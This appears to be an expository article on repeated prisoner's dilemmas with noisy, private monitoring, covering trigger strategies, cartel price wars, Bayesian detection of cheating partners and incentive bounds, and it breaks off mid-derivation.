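# Conditional cooperation when each player sees only noisy, private signals

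## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what players can observe

In conditional cooperation, a player cooperates as long as the partner seems to be cooperating and stops when the partner seems to have stopped. Game theorists study it mainly through the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players meet round after round and each could gain in any single round by cheating. When both players see exactly what the other did, the theory is old and largely settled. The analysis becomes harder when each sees only an unreliable sign of the other's conduct, and much harder when neither can see which sign the other received. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, lists secret price-cutting in cartels and trade in goods of uncertain quality among the examples of this last case.

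### Payoffs, patience and equilibrium

In each round both players choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or to defect. The row player's payoffs are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −ℓ |
| Defect | 1+g | 0 |

The gain g from defecting against a cooperator and the loss ℓ from cooperating with a defector are both positive, so defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Two self-interested players who meet once therefore both defect and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated.

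Repetition can change this, because what a player does in one round may affect how the partner behaves in later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round relative to the current one. It can represent either patience or the probability that the game continues for another round; the arithmetic is the same. To score a whole game, theorists weight the payoffs in successive rounds by 1, δ, δ² and so on, add them up and multiply the sum by 1−δ. A player who gets 1 in every round then scores 1, which makes it easy to see how far any strategy falls short of full cooperation.

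A player's history is everything that player has done and seen so far, and a strategy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching to another strategy while the partner's stays the same. Theorists usually also require the strategies to remain mutual best replies after every history, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

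Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran a laboratory version of the game with g = ℓ = 5/14, or about 0.357, and δ = 0.9, so that a game lasted ten rounds on average. When g equals ℓ, a player who cooperates lowers their own payoff by g and raises the partner's by 1+g, whatever the partner does. In this experiment, the partner's gain was 3.8 times the cooperator's loss.

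### Grim trigger and tit-for-tat

The simplest strategy that rewards cooperation is grim trigger. A player who uses it cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. Suppose that both players use it and both see each other's actions perfectly. A player who keeps cooperating scores 1. A player who defects now collects 1+g in this round and 0 in every later one, for a score of (1−δ)(1+g). Cooperation is the better choice if

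1 ≥ (1−δ)(1+g), which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1+g).

With g = 5/14, the threshold is 5/19, or about 0.26. A δ of 0.9 is well above this, and a player who cheats would score 0.136, compared with 1 for cooperating. The threat is also credible, because once one player starts defecting forever, the other can do no better than defect too. Neither therefore has a reason to call off the punishment alone.

Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. Someone who cheats a tit-for-tat player once and then resumes cooperating gains g in that round and loses 1+ℓ in the next, so cheating is not worthwhile if δ ≥ g/(1+ℓ). When g = ℓ, this is the same threshold as for grim trigger. After a defection, a tit-for-tat player will return to cooperation once the partner does, but a grim-trigger player never will.

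Aoyagi and colleagues call a strategy lenient if it does not always punish a single bad signal, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after punishing. Under perfect monitoring, neither quality affects the payoff of two players who cooperate, because punishment never starts. Even grim trigger, which is neither lenient nor forgiving, then earns the full score of 1.

But the game has many other equilibria, including one in which both players always defect and others in which they cooperate some of the time. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what that player could guarantee alone, which in this game is 0. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict whether it will occur. In a survey of laboratory games, *On the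 Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) found that cooperation was more likely when an equilibrium could support it.

### Stigler's secret price cuts

All of this assumes that players notice when someone cheats. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) drops that assumption in its theory of cartels, in which firms agree to charge a high price. Each firm would profit by secretly offering some customers a discount, and the others have no reliable way to find out. The price-cutter will deny it or blame a disobedient subordinate. Buyers are unreliable too, because they often invent lower offers to see whether a seller will match them. A firm can observe its own sales, but it loses customers for many minor reasons as well as to rivals' discounts. After a bad month, it cannot tell whether a rival cut its price or demand was weak.

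Stigler treated detecting price cuts as a statistical problem. Suppose ten sellers share a hundred buyers, and each buyer returns to its usual seller with probability 0.9. Each seller then has ten regular customers and expects to lose one each round. A seller suspects a rival when it loses more customers than expected, by over one standard deviation, and an unusually large share of them go to that rival. Chance alone produces that combination about 10 per cent of the time. Even so, a price-cutter that stays just below the threshold for suspicion can raise its sales by 5.4 per cent at the expense of each rival, or about 50 per cent in all. If the nine rivals pool their records, the most it can gain undetected falls to about 29 per cent.

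More observations also help. Carlton and Peltzman's *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the firm to a gambler who wonders whether a die is fair. The gambler should lose 15 rounds in 50 by chance but has lost 20, which is poor luck, about one and a half standard deviations from the average. Losing 400 rounds in 1,000 is the same rate of loss, but it is almost seven standard deviations from the average, so nobody would keep playing.

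Stigler noted that this difficulty disappears when the buyer is a government that takes sealed bids and opens them in public. Every firm then learns every price accurately and at once, and also knows what the other firms have learned. Stigler predicted that collusion would work better against such buyers.

### Perfect, public and private monitoring

Later theorists turned that distinction into a classification. In *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, Wolitzky (2024) calls monitoring perfect if the players see each other's actions exactly. It is public if they all see the same noisy signal of those actions, as when several firms watch a single market price, and private if each player receives a signal that the others may not share. Wolitzky's example of private monitoring is Stigler's model, in which each firm sets a price and then sees its own sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) instead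 read the model as a market in which prices are hidden and the quantities that firms sell are public. Stigler's paper allows both readings, because his firms start with only their own customer records, which fits the private label, and may then pool them.

After each round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player can receive either a good signal, which suggests that the partner cooperated, or a bad one, which suggests that the partner defected. The error rate ε is the probability that the signal is wrong. Aoyagi and colleagues set it at 0.1 in their noisy treatments.

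With private signals, one has to know both the error rate ε and how the two players' errors are correlated. Signals are conditionally independent if, given the actions taken, one player's signal carries no information about the other's. Suppose both players cooperate and ε = 0.1. Under independence, both get a good signal with probability 0.81, exactly one gets a bad signal with probability 0.18, and both get bad signals with probability 0.01. A player who sees a bad signal still thinks it 90 per cent likely that the partner saw a good one.

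Almost-public monitoring is at the other extreme. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, define it so that a player who receives a signal can be nearly certain that the others received the matching one. Two shops on the same street may come close to this if their sales fall mainly when rain keeps everyone at home. Each shop's sales can be just as misleading about the other's conduct as before, but the two shops will usually be misled on the same day.

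In the standard models, the payoff a player actually receives depends only on its own action and its own signal, so the player learns nothing more about the other's action by looking at its earnings. In the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, a cooperator received 46 points with a good signal and 8 with a bad one, while a defector received 54 or 16. Averaged over the signal errors, the points came to 42.2 each for mutual cooperation and 19.8 each for mutual defection, with 50.2 for a player who defected against a cooperator and 11.8 for the cooperator. Subtracting 19.8 and dividing by 22.4 gives the 1, 0, 1+g and −ℓ of the table above, with g and ℓ both equal to 5/14.

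### When everyone sees the same bad signal

When all players see the same noisy signal, they can still cooperate, but they gain less from it. The classic account, *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), concerns a cartel whose members choose how much to produce. No firm sees another's output, but all of them see the market price, which falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand happens to be weak.

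The firms settle on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each produces its small share of the monopoly output. When the price drops below it, they all switch to the larger, competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then return to the smaller one. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes such a price war more likely, and a well-chosen trigger makes that risk just outweigh the gain. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) shows that a lower trigger price leads to fewer price wars but makes overproducing more tempting, while longer wars reduce the temptation but lose more profit.

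No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium. Every firm can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce, so it knows that a low price came from weak demand, yet the firms still fight the price war. If they let the low price pass, overproduction would carry no penalty, and firms would overproduce in the next period. Green and Porter drew a lesson for competition policy from this. In their model price wars sustain the cartel, whereas economists had tended to take recurring price wars as evidence that a cartel was falling apart. Their illustration is an industry with weekly prices in which a ten-week price war breaks out about once a year, with figures chosen to be close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

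The same reasoning carries over to the prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 5/14, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Suppose that each player's action produces a signal, with errors independent of each other, and that both players see both signals. Under grim trigger, any bad signal about either player starts permanent defection. Two players who cooperate faithfully get through a round without one with probability (1−ε)², or 0.81. In the other 19 per cent of rounds cooperation ends for good, so it lasts a little over five rounds on average. If v is the score, then

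v = (1−δ) + δ(1−ε)²v, and so v = (1−δ)/(1−δ+δε(2−ε)) = 0.1/0.271 = 0.369.

This is still an equilibrium, since a player who defected once and then went back to following the strategy would score only about 0.166, compared with 0.369 for following it throughout. But a gap that large means the punishment is much heavier than it needs to be, and here, unlike under perfect monitoring, the players actually suffer it. More patient players do even worse with the same strategy, scoring about 0.05 at δ = 0.99, because they care more about the long stretch of defection that is sure to come.

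A lighter punishment does much better. Wolitzky analyses a "tolerant" grim trigger, under which the players respond to a bad signal with permanent defection only some of the time. They use a shared lottery so that both switch or neither does. The best version sets the chance of punishment just high enough to deter cheating. In the example, that chance is about 6 per cent after any round with a bad signal, cooperation lasts about 86 rounds on average, and the score rises to 0.906. Two other rules need no lottery. The players can defect together for one round after any bad signal and then start again, or defect for ever only when both signals are bad in the same round. All four rules in the table are equilibria at δ = 0.9.

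| Rule when both players see both signals | Chance per round that punishment starts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Defect for ever after any bad signal | 0.19 | 0.369 |
| Defect for one round after any bad signal | 0.19 | 0.854 |
| Defect for ever, with probability 0.06, after any bad signal | 0.012 | 0.906 |
| Defect for ever only after two bad signals in one round | 0.01 | 0.917 |

The last rule does well because it relies on two bad signals, which are stronger evidence of defection than the presence of at least one. A single defection raises the chance of at least one bad signal from 0.19 to 0.91, a little under fivefold. It raises the chance of two bad signals ninefold, from 0.01 to 0.09.

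All these rules still waste some of the players' payoffs, because they deter cheating by making both players worse off. Wolitzky shows that patience does not reduce this waste for the tolerant trigger. More patient players can punish less often, but each punishment harms them more. These two effects cancel, and the waste depends instead on how informative the signal is.

The players can avoid this problem if the signals indicate which of them probably defected. Suppose a player pays the partner a fine whenever the signal of that player's own action is bad. Defecting raises the chance of a fine from 0.1 to 0.9, so a fine of g/0.8, about 0.45, is enough to deter it. The fines cancel on average, and both players score 1. Without money, the suspected player can compensate the partner by cooperating for a while as the partner defects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin built a folk theorem for public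 monitoring on this idea in 1994. In Levin's account of their conditions, the signals must statistically reveal both that someone has deviated and which player it was. Very patient players can then get as close as they like to full cooperation, but they generally can't reach it. A single shared signal that reads only "good" or "bad" may not meet these conditions. In Wolitzky's example of two partners on a joint project, a bad result counts equally against both, so moving rewards from one to the other cannot encourage both to work.

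All of these arrangements depend on a signal that every player observes. In Green and Porter's model, the firms "must all observe the realization of a common variable" to keep track of whether the industry is in a collusive or a punishing phase. When the price is low, each firm knows to start the price war, knows that all the others are starting it, knows that they know this too, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge. It allows the players to enter and leave a punishment together, without having to guess which phase the others are in.

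Mailath and Morris explain that players under public monitoring can use the shared record of signals to coordinate what they do next, whereas players under private monitoring have no shared record. Suppose the players in the earlier example face the same error rate of 0.1, but each sees only the signal about the other. If both cooperate in the first round, the probability that at least one of them sees a bad signal is 0.19. In 18 of every 19 such cases, only one player sees a bad signal, and the other does not know that anything went wrong.

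## Why simple trigger strategies fail when signals are private

When a bad signal is public, both players know to start punishing together, but a private signal doesn't coordinate them this way. A player who expected the partner to cooperate will attribute a private bad signal to noise and expect the partner, who noticed nothing, to keep cooperating. That player therefore does better by ignoring the signal. But if both players ignore bad signals, neither is punished for cheating.

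### A two-round example

*Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky 2024) shows the problem using a two-round example from a textbook by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson. In the first round, two players, here called Ann and Bob, play a prisoner's dilemma. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. In the second round, each chooses Good or Bad. They get 3 each if both choose Good, 1 each if both choose Bad, and 0 each if their choices differ. The second round represents the rest of a long relationship, which can go well, go badly, or suffer because the players fail to coordinate.

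Suppose first that they see each other's actions exactly. They can plan to cooperate, then both choose Good if neither defected and Bad if anyone did. Following the plan gives each player 2 + 3 = 5, while defecting gives 3 + 1 = 4. The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to choose Bad gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by choosing Good.

Now suppose each player sees only a private signal of the other's action, wrong with probability 0.1, and the errors are independent. The natural plan is to cooperate, then choose Good after a good signal and Bad after a bad one. Ann cooperates and gets a bad signal. Under the plan Bob cooperated for certain, so she concludes the signal was wrong. Bob's signal depends on Ann's action, and she cooperated, so he probably saw a good signal and will choose Good. If p is the probability that he saw a good signal, her expected payoff is 3p from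 Good and 1−p from Bad, so Good is better whenever p is above 1/4. Here p is 0.9, so she expects 2.7 from Good and 0.1 from Bad, the same as after a good signal.

Ann therefore never punishes, and by the same reasoning neither does Bob. Either of them can defect in the first round and get 3 + 3 = 6 instead of 5, so the plan fails.

*Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and van Damme, 1997) makes the same argument about two traders, one shipping lychees and the other mangoes. Good fruit sometimes spoils on the way, and neither trader sees what the other shipped or received. A trader who receives bad fruit but believes the other always ships good fruit will blame the journey and keep trading. The same problem arises when only one side can cheat. A customer who expects a seller to always supply high quality should treat a bad item as bad luck and buy again, which leaves the seller free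 to cut quality.

### The result for strict equilibria

A strict equilibrium is one in which any player who deviates does strictly worse. Nobody randomises in such an equilibrium, since players only randomise between actions with equal payoffs. By Wolitzky's theorem, if signals are conditionally independent and a bad signal has any chance of appearing when both players cooperate, then both players defect in the first round of every strict equilibrium.

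The proof applies to any strict equilibrium. Given the first-round actions that the equilibrium prescribes, Ann's signal gives her no information about Bob's, so she assigns the same probability to his choosing Good whichever signal she saw. Her expected payoff from Good is therefore the same after either signal, and so is her expected payoff from Bad. Because the equilibrium is strict, one choice is strictly better, and she must make it after both signals. The same is true of Bob. Neither player's first-round action can then affect the other's second-round choice, so each defects in the first round to get the highest payoff there.

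The proof does not depend on the size of the error rate. Without noise, the best strict equilibrium pays each player 5. With an error rate of one in ten or one in a billion, the best one pays 3, which the players get by defecting in the first round and choosing Good in the second. Bhaskar and van Damme call this drop a "dramatic discontinuity". Public signals do not cause a sudden drop. If both players saw both signals and chose Bad after any bad one, each would get 4.62 at an error rate of one in ten, and this payoff would rise smoothly towards 5 as errors became rarer.

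Simple trigger strategies fail under even slight noise because players attribute a bad signal to error. Without noise, a bad signal would prove that the partner defected. With any noise, it could come from an error or a defection, and the equilibrium gives defection a probability of zero, so error is the likelier explanation however rare errors are. This result depends on players being completely certain of each other's strategies. If errors were one in a billion, a player with even a slight doubt about the partner would take a bad signal as strong evidence of defection.

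Whether the errors are independent matters just as much. Bhaskar and van Damme let the errors have a correlation ρ, so that the same bad weather might spoil both crates. After a player sees a bad signal, the probability that the partner saw a good one is (1−ρ)(1−ε). In the two-round game a player will punish only if this probability is at most 1/4, which at ε = 0.1 requires a correlation of at least 0.72. Under almost-public monitoring the correlation is high enough for players to punish. If the correlation is just below 0.75, more noise can make players willing to punish. With a correlation of 0.73, they will punish at an error rate of 0.1 but not at 0.05, because rarer errors make it less likely that the partner was misled as well.

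### Grim trigger in the infinitely repeated game

The same reasoning applies when there is no last round. Take the game with g = ℓ = 5/14, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and suppose that Ann and Bob both plan to follow grim trigger, each acting on a private signal. Three values are needed to work out what Ann should do after a bad signal in the first round. Let X be her score when she has started to defect and Bob is still cooperating, Y her score when Bob has started to defect and she is still cooperating, and v her score when both are cooperating. Each player who is still cooperating fails to notice a defection with probability ε per round, so

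X = (1−δ)(1+g)/(1−δε) = 0.149,

Y = −(1−δ)ℓ/(1−δε) = −0.039,

v = (1−δ) + δ[(1−ε)²v + ε(1−ε)(X+Y)], and so v = 0.402.

Bob saw a good signal with probability 0.9. If Ann punishes as grim trigger requires, she scores 0.9X, or 0.134. If she ignores this one bad signal and then returns to grim trigger, she scores 0.9v + 0.1Y, or 0.358, which is well over twice as much. At an error rate of one in a million, ignoring the signal would score about seven times as much as punishing, because punishing would end nearly perfect cooperation in response to a false signal.

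In *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues (2012) describe a program they wrote to check whether a simple rule is an equilibrium. They report that grim trigger can be an equilibrium under some private signals. Except in cases of exact indifference, the errors in those signals must be correlated. If the errors are independent, a player has the same beliefs about the partner after either first-round signal, so the player cannot strictly prefer to cooperate after one and defect after the other.

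Hitoshi Matsushima had established a general version of the result in *On the theory of repeated games with private information* (1991). It replaces strictness with a condition called independence of irrelevant information, which requires a player to behave the same way after any two histories that leave the player with the same beliefs about what the partner has done and seen. As Wolitzky states the theorem, it covers any game whose single round has just one Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, provided that signals are conditionally independent and that every signal can occur after any actions. The only equilibrium of the repeated game that meets the condition and involves no randomising is then to play the one-round equilibrium in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means constant defection and a score of 0.

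The proof works forward from the first round. First-round signals do not change what a player believes about the partner's history, so both players ignore them. First-round defections therefore go unpunished, and both players defect in that round. The same argument then applies to the second round, and so on.

### Two ways out

Under the theorem, players with independent signals can sustain cooperation only by randomising or by responding to signals that carry no information.

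Randomising works because it gives players something to learn. If Bob sometimes defects at the start, a bad signal is evidence that he did so and will defect again, so Ann has good reason to defect too. Bhaskar and van Damme conclude that under private monitoring "cooperation requires defection". Their construction does poorly in the two-round game above. As errors become rare, each player must defect in the first round about half the time, and each gets a total of about 2.5. They would each get 3 by simply defecting in the first round and choosing Good in the second. In the infinitely repeated game, a randomised version of grim trigger can do much better for some discount factors, but strategies of this type do badly when players are very patient. Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, considered all equilibria in which players never return to cooperation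 once they have started to defect. When the players are patient enough, every such equilibrium gives them a score close to 0.

The other solution is to give up independence of irrelevant information. Ann may then be more likely to defect after a bad signal even if she knows it was an error. This doesn't make her worse off if Bob's strategy makes cooperating and defecting equally good for her, which it can do at every point in the game. Belief-free equilibria use this idea.

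A ban on randomising does not by itself rule out cooperation. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, describes Matsushima's 1991 theorem as showing that, in general, players who do not randomise must repeat the one-round equilibrium, so any positive result needs mixed strategies. But Matsushima (2001), in *The Folk Theorem with Private Monitoring*, later proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals in which the players never randomise. The extra condition in the 1991 theorem is therefore essential.

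### What noise does to two tit-for-tat players

Grim trigger has an incentive problem even when errors are so rare that two players who followed it faithfully would lose almost nothing. Tit-for-tat also has problems when both players follow it mechanically, without asking whether it is in their interest.

Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat and are cooperating when Ann gets a false bad signal. She defects in the next round while Bob cooperates. Bob then copies her defection while she copies his cooperation, and they take turns defecting until another error interrupts the pattern. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) describes this alternation and analyses such pairs as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next round depend only on the current one. With independent signal errors, the chain for two tit-for-tat players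 is as follows.

| This round | Next: both cooperate | Next: only Ann cooperates | Next: only Bob cooperates | Next: both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (1−ε)² | ε(1−ε) | ε(1−ε) | ε² |
| Only Ann cooperates | ε(1−ε) | ε² | (1−ε)² | ε(1−ε) |
| Only Bob cooperates | ε(1−ε) | (1−ε)² | ε² | ε(1−ε) |
| Both defect | ε² | ε(1−ε) | ε(1−ε) | (1−ε)² |

Each row and each column adds up to 1, so if all four situations have probability 1/4 in one round, they also have probability 1/4 in the next. For any ε between 0 and 1, the pair can get from every situation to every other, so this is the only distribution that play can settle into. However small the error rate, each player cooperates exactly half the time in the long run, the same as if both chose their actions by tossing coins.

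The error rate determines how quickly this happens. If each player cooperates with probability x in one round, the probability in the next is (1−ε)x + ε(1−x), which brings it closer to one half by a factor of 1−2ε. At ε = 0.1 the cooperation rate goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.82 and 0.756, and is down to 0.55 by the eleventh round. At ε = 0.001 it takes almost 350 rounds to fall halfway from 1 to one half. Because g = ℓ in the example, a player's expected payoff in each round equals the cooperation rate, and the score for the whole game is

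1/2 + (1/2)(1−δ)/(1−δ(1−2ε)) = 0.679.

At an error rate of 0.001, the score would be 0.991. So in a game that lasts ten rounds on average, tit-for-tat performs well when errors are very rare but badly when the error rate is one in ten.

Correlated errors do not help here, although they can make grim trigger work. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) sets up the private-signal game with separate probabilities for an error that misleads one player and an error that misleads both. With those probabilities in the table, the columns still add up to 1. The cooperation rate depends only on how often each player is misled, and it falls towards one half at the same speed as with independent errors.

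A similar collapse appears in an evolutionary model. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, studied populations in which individuals play repeated games with their neighbours on a network and tend to copy the successful ones. Under fixed rules that respond only to the partner's last move, such as tit-for-tat, repetition made cooperation much easier to establish when nobody made mistakes. With any positive rate of mistakes in carrying out moves, this advantage over one-shot games disappeared. Individuals revise their strategies only after play has reached its long-run pattern, so even the rarest mistakes have time to take full effect. Rules that also respond to the player's own last move kept an advantage at low error rates.

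A player who remembers its own moves can repair some mistakes. Yi and colleagues propose a rule under which a player normally uses tit-for-tat but, after defecting by mistake, does the opposite of the partner's last move until cooperation returns. They assume that players sometimes make the wrong move but always see moves correctly, so a player who defects by mistake knows it. With private signals, Ann may see a defection that never took place, and Bob can't know this until she retaliates.

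Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium in this example either. If Bob plays it, each time Ann cooperates she gives up 0.357 now and raises the probability that he cooperates in the next round by 0.8. That increase is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.357 = 0.977 to her regardless of what has happened before, so her best reply is to cooperate in every round, whatever her signals. She then scores 0.878, compared with 0.679 if she plays tit-for-tat herself. Bob retaliates much more strongly than he needs to, since a response a little over a third as strong would leave her indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

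Tit-for-tat has this weakness even without noise. After a single defection, a player who defects in return starts the alternation and scores 0.545, while one who cooperates restores full cooperation and scores 1. Joe and colleagues point out that tit-for-tat does not prescribe mutual best replies after a deviation, though they found that it can be an equilibrium when both players nearly always receive the same signal. Under perfect monitoring, the flaw does not affect two tit-for-tat players because neither defects first, but noisy signals trigger it repeatedly. If both switch to unconditional cooperation, each scores 1, but a newcomer who always defects scores 1.357 against either.

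## How much evidence it takes to tell an unlucky partner from a cheat

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat respond to a bad signal without weighing the probability that the partner defected. One can study that probability separately from strategy by assuming that each partner has a fixed type and behaves the same way whatever the other player does.

### One bad signal

Suppose that one partner in ten always defects, the rest always cooperate, and each signal is wrong with probability ε = 0.1. Among 100 partners, the 10 defectors produce 9 bad signals per round on average, and the 90 cooperators also produce 9. A player who sees one bad signal should therefore put the chance that the partner is a defector at 50 per cent.

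Bayes' rule gives the same answer if we multiply the odds that the partner is a defector by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal from a defector divided by its probability from a cooperator. For a bad signal the ratio is (1−ε)/ε, or 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. Kaplow (2024), writing about trials, stresses the difference between a likelihood ratio and the probability of guilt given the evidence. Here, a bad signal is nine times as probable if the partner is a defector than if the partner is a cooperator, but a partner with a bad signal is only 50 per cent likely to be a defector, because defectors are rare.

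A second bad signal raises the probability to 90 per cent, and a third to almost 99 per cent, while each good signal cancels one bad one. If the signals are less accurate, with ε = 0.4, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so one bad signal raises the probability from 10 to 14 per cent. Bad signals must then outnumber good ones by six before the partner is more likely than not to be a defector.

### Constant and occasional cheats

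It takes only a few rounds to detect a partner who always defects. At ε = 0.1, a player who accuses anyone with at least three bad signals in five rounds will wrongly accuse a cooperator 0.9 per cent of the time and fail to accuse a constant defector equally often.

Someone who cheats only occasionally is much harder to catch. A partner who defects at random in 5 per cent of rounds produces a bad signal with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14, compared with 0.10 for an honest partner. Over n rounds, the share of bad signals from an honest partner has a standard deviation of √(ε(1−ε)/n), or 0.3/√n. If the partner defects in a fraction f of rounds, the gap between the two rates is f(1−2ε), and it equals z standard deviations when

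n = z²ε(1−ε) / (f²(1−2ε)²).

For f = 0.05 and z = 3, n is about 506 rounds. Halving the rate of cheating, f, quadruples that number. At ε = 0.4, with f and z unchanged, the player would need 21,600 rounds.

Even after 500 rounds, a player is left with a good deal of doubt. Over that many rounds, an honest partner produces 50 bad signals on average and one who occasionally cheats produces 70, but both numbers vary by chance. The player has to choose how many bad signals justify an accusation. With a lower threshold, the player catches more cheats but also accuses more honest partners.

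| Bad signals in 500 rounds needed for an accusation | Honest partners accused | Occasional cheats missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 8% | 9% |
| 70 | 0.3% | 48% |

If one partner in ten is an occasional cheat and the threshold is 60, more than four in ten of the accused are honest. The player would need about 1,400 rounds to reduce both kinds of error to 1 per cent.

Few relationships in the running example last nearly that long, since at δ = 0.9 the average game has ten rounds. In ten rounds, the occasional cheat has a 60 per cent chance of never defecting. The rule that best separates the two types over that span is to accuse a partner after two or more bad signals. It catches 42 per cent of occasional cheats but also accuses 26 per cent of honest partners.

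A player cannot tell bad luck from cheating by a single signal, because cooperating and cheating can each produce either signal. No fixed number of rounds is enough to expose every cheat, since a partner can cheat rarely enough to look almost exactly like an honest one. But if the rate of cheating is fixed, however low, and the game lasts long enough, the player can make both false accusations and missed cheats as rare as desired.

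That last result holds only if the player knows the error rate, because an honest partner observed with an error rate of 0.14 produces the same distribution of signals as the occasional cheat observed with an error rate of 0.1. Even a long record may not show when a partner cheated. If a player is certain that a partner defects in 5 per cent of rounds, and the error rate is 0.1, any particular bad signal is still only 32 per cent likely to reflect a real defection.

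### Punishing partners who are known to be innocent

These examples include some partners who really are cheats. In an equilibrium where everyone cooperates, players know that no one cheats, so they attribute every bad signal to error. If they thought there was even a one-in-a-million chance that a partner always defects, seven bad signals in a row at ε = 0.1 would make constant defection the more likely explanation.

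Every punishment in such an equilibrium therefore falls on someone who did nothing wrong, as in the price wars that Green and Porter describe. The players' strategies specify in advance which signals trigger punishment, and this deters cheating without anyone having to believe that the punished player is guilty.

Employment contracts have the same feature. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes an employer who cannot see whether an employee works hard and can only pay according to results. The employee dislikes risk, so the employer would like to pay a flat wage, but then the employee would have no reason to make an effort. In the best contract, pay s after a result x satisfies

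1/u′(s) = λ + μ(1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)),

where u′ is the value to the employee of a little more pay, λ and μ are positive constants, and f_L and f_H are the probabilities (or densities) of the result under low and high effort. A result that is more likely under low effort lowers pay below the flat wage, and the stronger the evidence, the larger the cut. The employer seems to be judging how hard the employee worked. Yet the employer knows that the contract has already made high effort worthwhile, so there is, in Holmström's words, "nothing to infer".

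Punishment should therefore depend only on signals that carry information about the action. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. If a policyholder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the size of the loss adds no information about the precautions. The policyholder should then pay a fixed amount towards any loss, and the insurer should cover the rest.

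Holmström also describes a case in which a diligent employee's results always lie above some minimum, while a lazy employee's sometimes fall below it. A result below the minimum then proves laziness, so the employer can punish it severely without ever harming a diligent employee. In the prisoner's dilemma with noisy signals, a bad signal doesn't prove defection, because a cooperating player sometimes produces one too.

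The strength of punishment as an incentive depends on how much likelier a cheat is to suffer it than an honest player. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* derives this for courts. Let p_H be the probability of a penalty s for someone who commits a harmful act and p_B the probability for someone who does not. If the authorities examine a fraction π of all acts, a person commits the harmful act only when the private benefit exceeds π(p_H − p_B)s. A court therefore deters the most people by choosing the standard of proof that makes p_H − p_B largest.

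Kaplow points out that this differs from asking whether the accused is more likely guilty than not. In the 500-round example, the gap between an occasional cheat's chance of being accused and an honest partner's is largest at a threshold of 60 bad signals, whatever the share of cheats. Requiring guilt to be more likely than innocence raises the threshold to 66 when one partner in ten is an occasional cheat, and to 72 when one in a hundred is. If nobody cheats, this requirement never allows punishment, so it gives nobody a reason to stay honest.

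Kaplow's simple model treats penalties as costless to society, whereas in a repeated game punishment often destroys some of the gains from cooperation. Suppose each bad signal brings the suspected player a penalty just large enough to deter defection. With a one-round gain of g, the penalty must be g/(p_H − p_B), and an honest player suffers it with probability p_B. The expected cost to an honest player is therefore

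g·p_B/(p_H − p_B) = g/(R−1),

where R = p_H/p_B is the likelihood ratio of a bad signal. With g = 5/14, this cost is 0.045 per round at ε = 0.1 and 0.71 at ε = 0.4, compared with the 1 that each player gets from mutual cooperation. At error rates above about 0.42 it exceeds 1, and the players would do better to defect throughout than to deter defection in this way. The fines described earlier avoid this loss because they go to the partner.

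Mistaken penalties can also discourage useful behaviour. Kaplow's examples are doctors who turn away high-risk patients for fear of lawsuits and firms that avoid promotional prices for fear of competition law. When such effects matter, the best standard of proof also depends on how harmful the offence is and how often people have the chance to engage in the useful behaviour. The repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves this effect out, because its players cannot refuse to deal with each other.

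### A limit on the strength of incentives

How strong can incentives be when signals are noisy and players discount the future? Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that in every Nash equilibrium, for every player and every way of deviating,

deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

The deviation gain is how much the player would gain by deviating in a single round, averaged over all rounds. Earlier rounds get more weight in this average, as they do in the score. The payoff variance measures how much the player's one-round payoff varies over the game, using the same weights. It matters because players can be rewarded or punished only through better or worse rounds.

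Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the distribution of signals. Let p(y) be the probability of signal y if the player follows the equilibrium and p′(y) its probability if the player deviates. The likelihood ratio difference is L(y) = (p(y) − p′(y))/p(y). Detectability is the average of L(y)² under p, which statisticians call the χ²-divergence.

For a signal with error rate ε, suppose the equilibrium calls for cooperation and the player defects. Then L is (1−2ε)/(1−ε) for a good signal and −(1−2ε)/ε for a bad one. At ε = 0.1 these are 0.89 and −8. The bad signal is rare but carries far more information, and the two values average to zero. Averaging the squares gives

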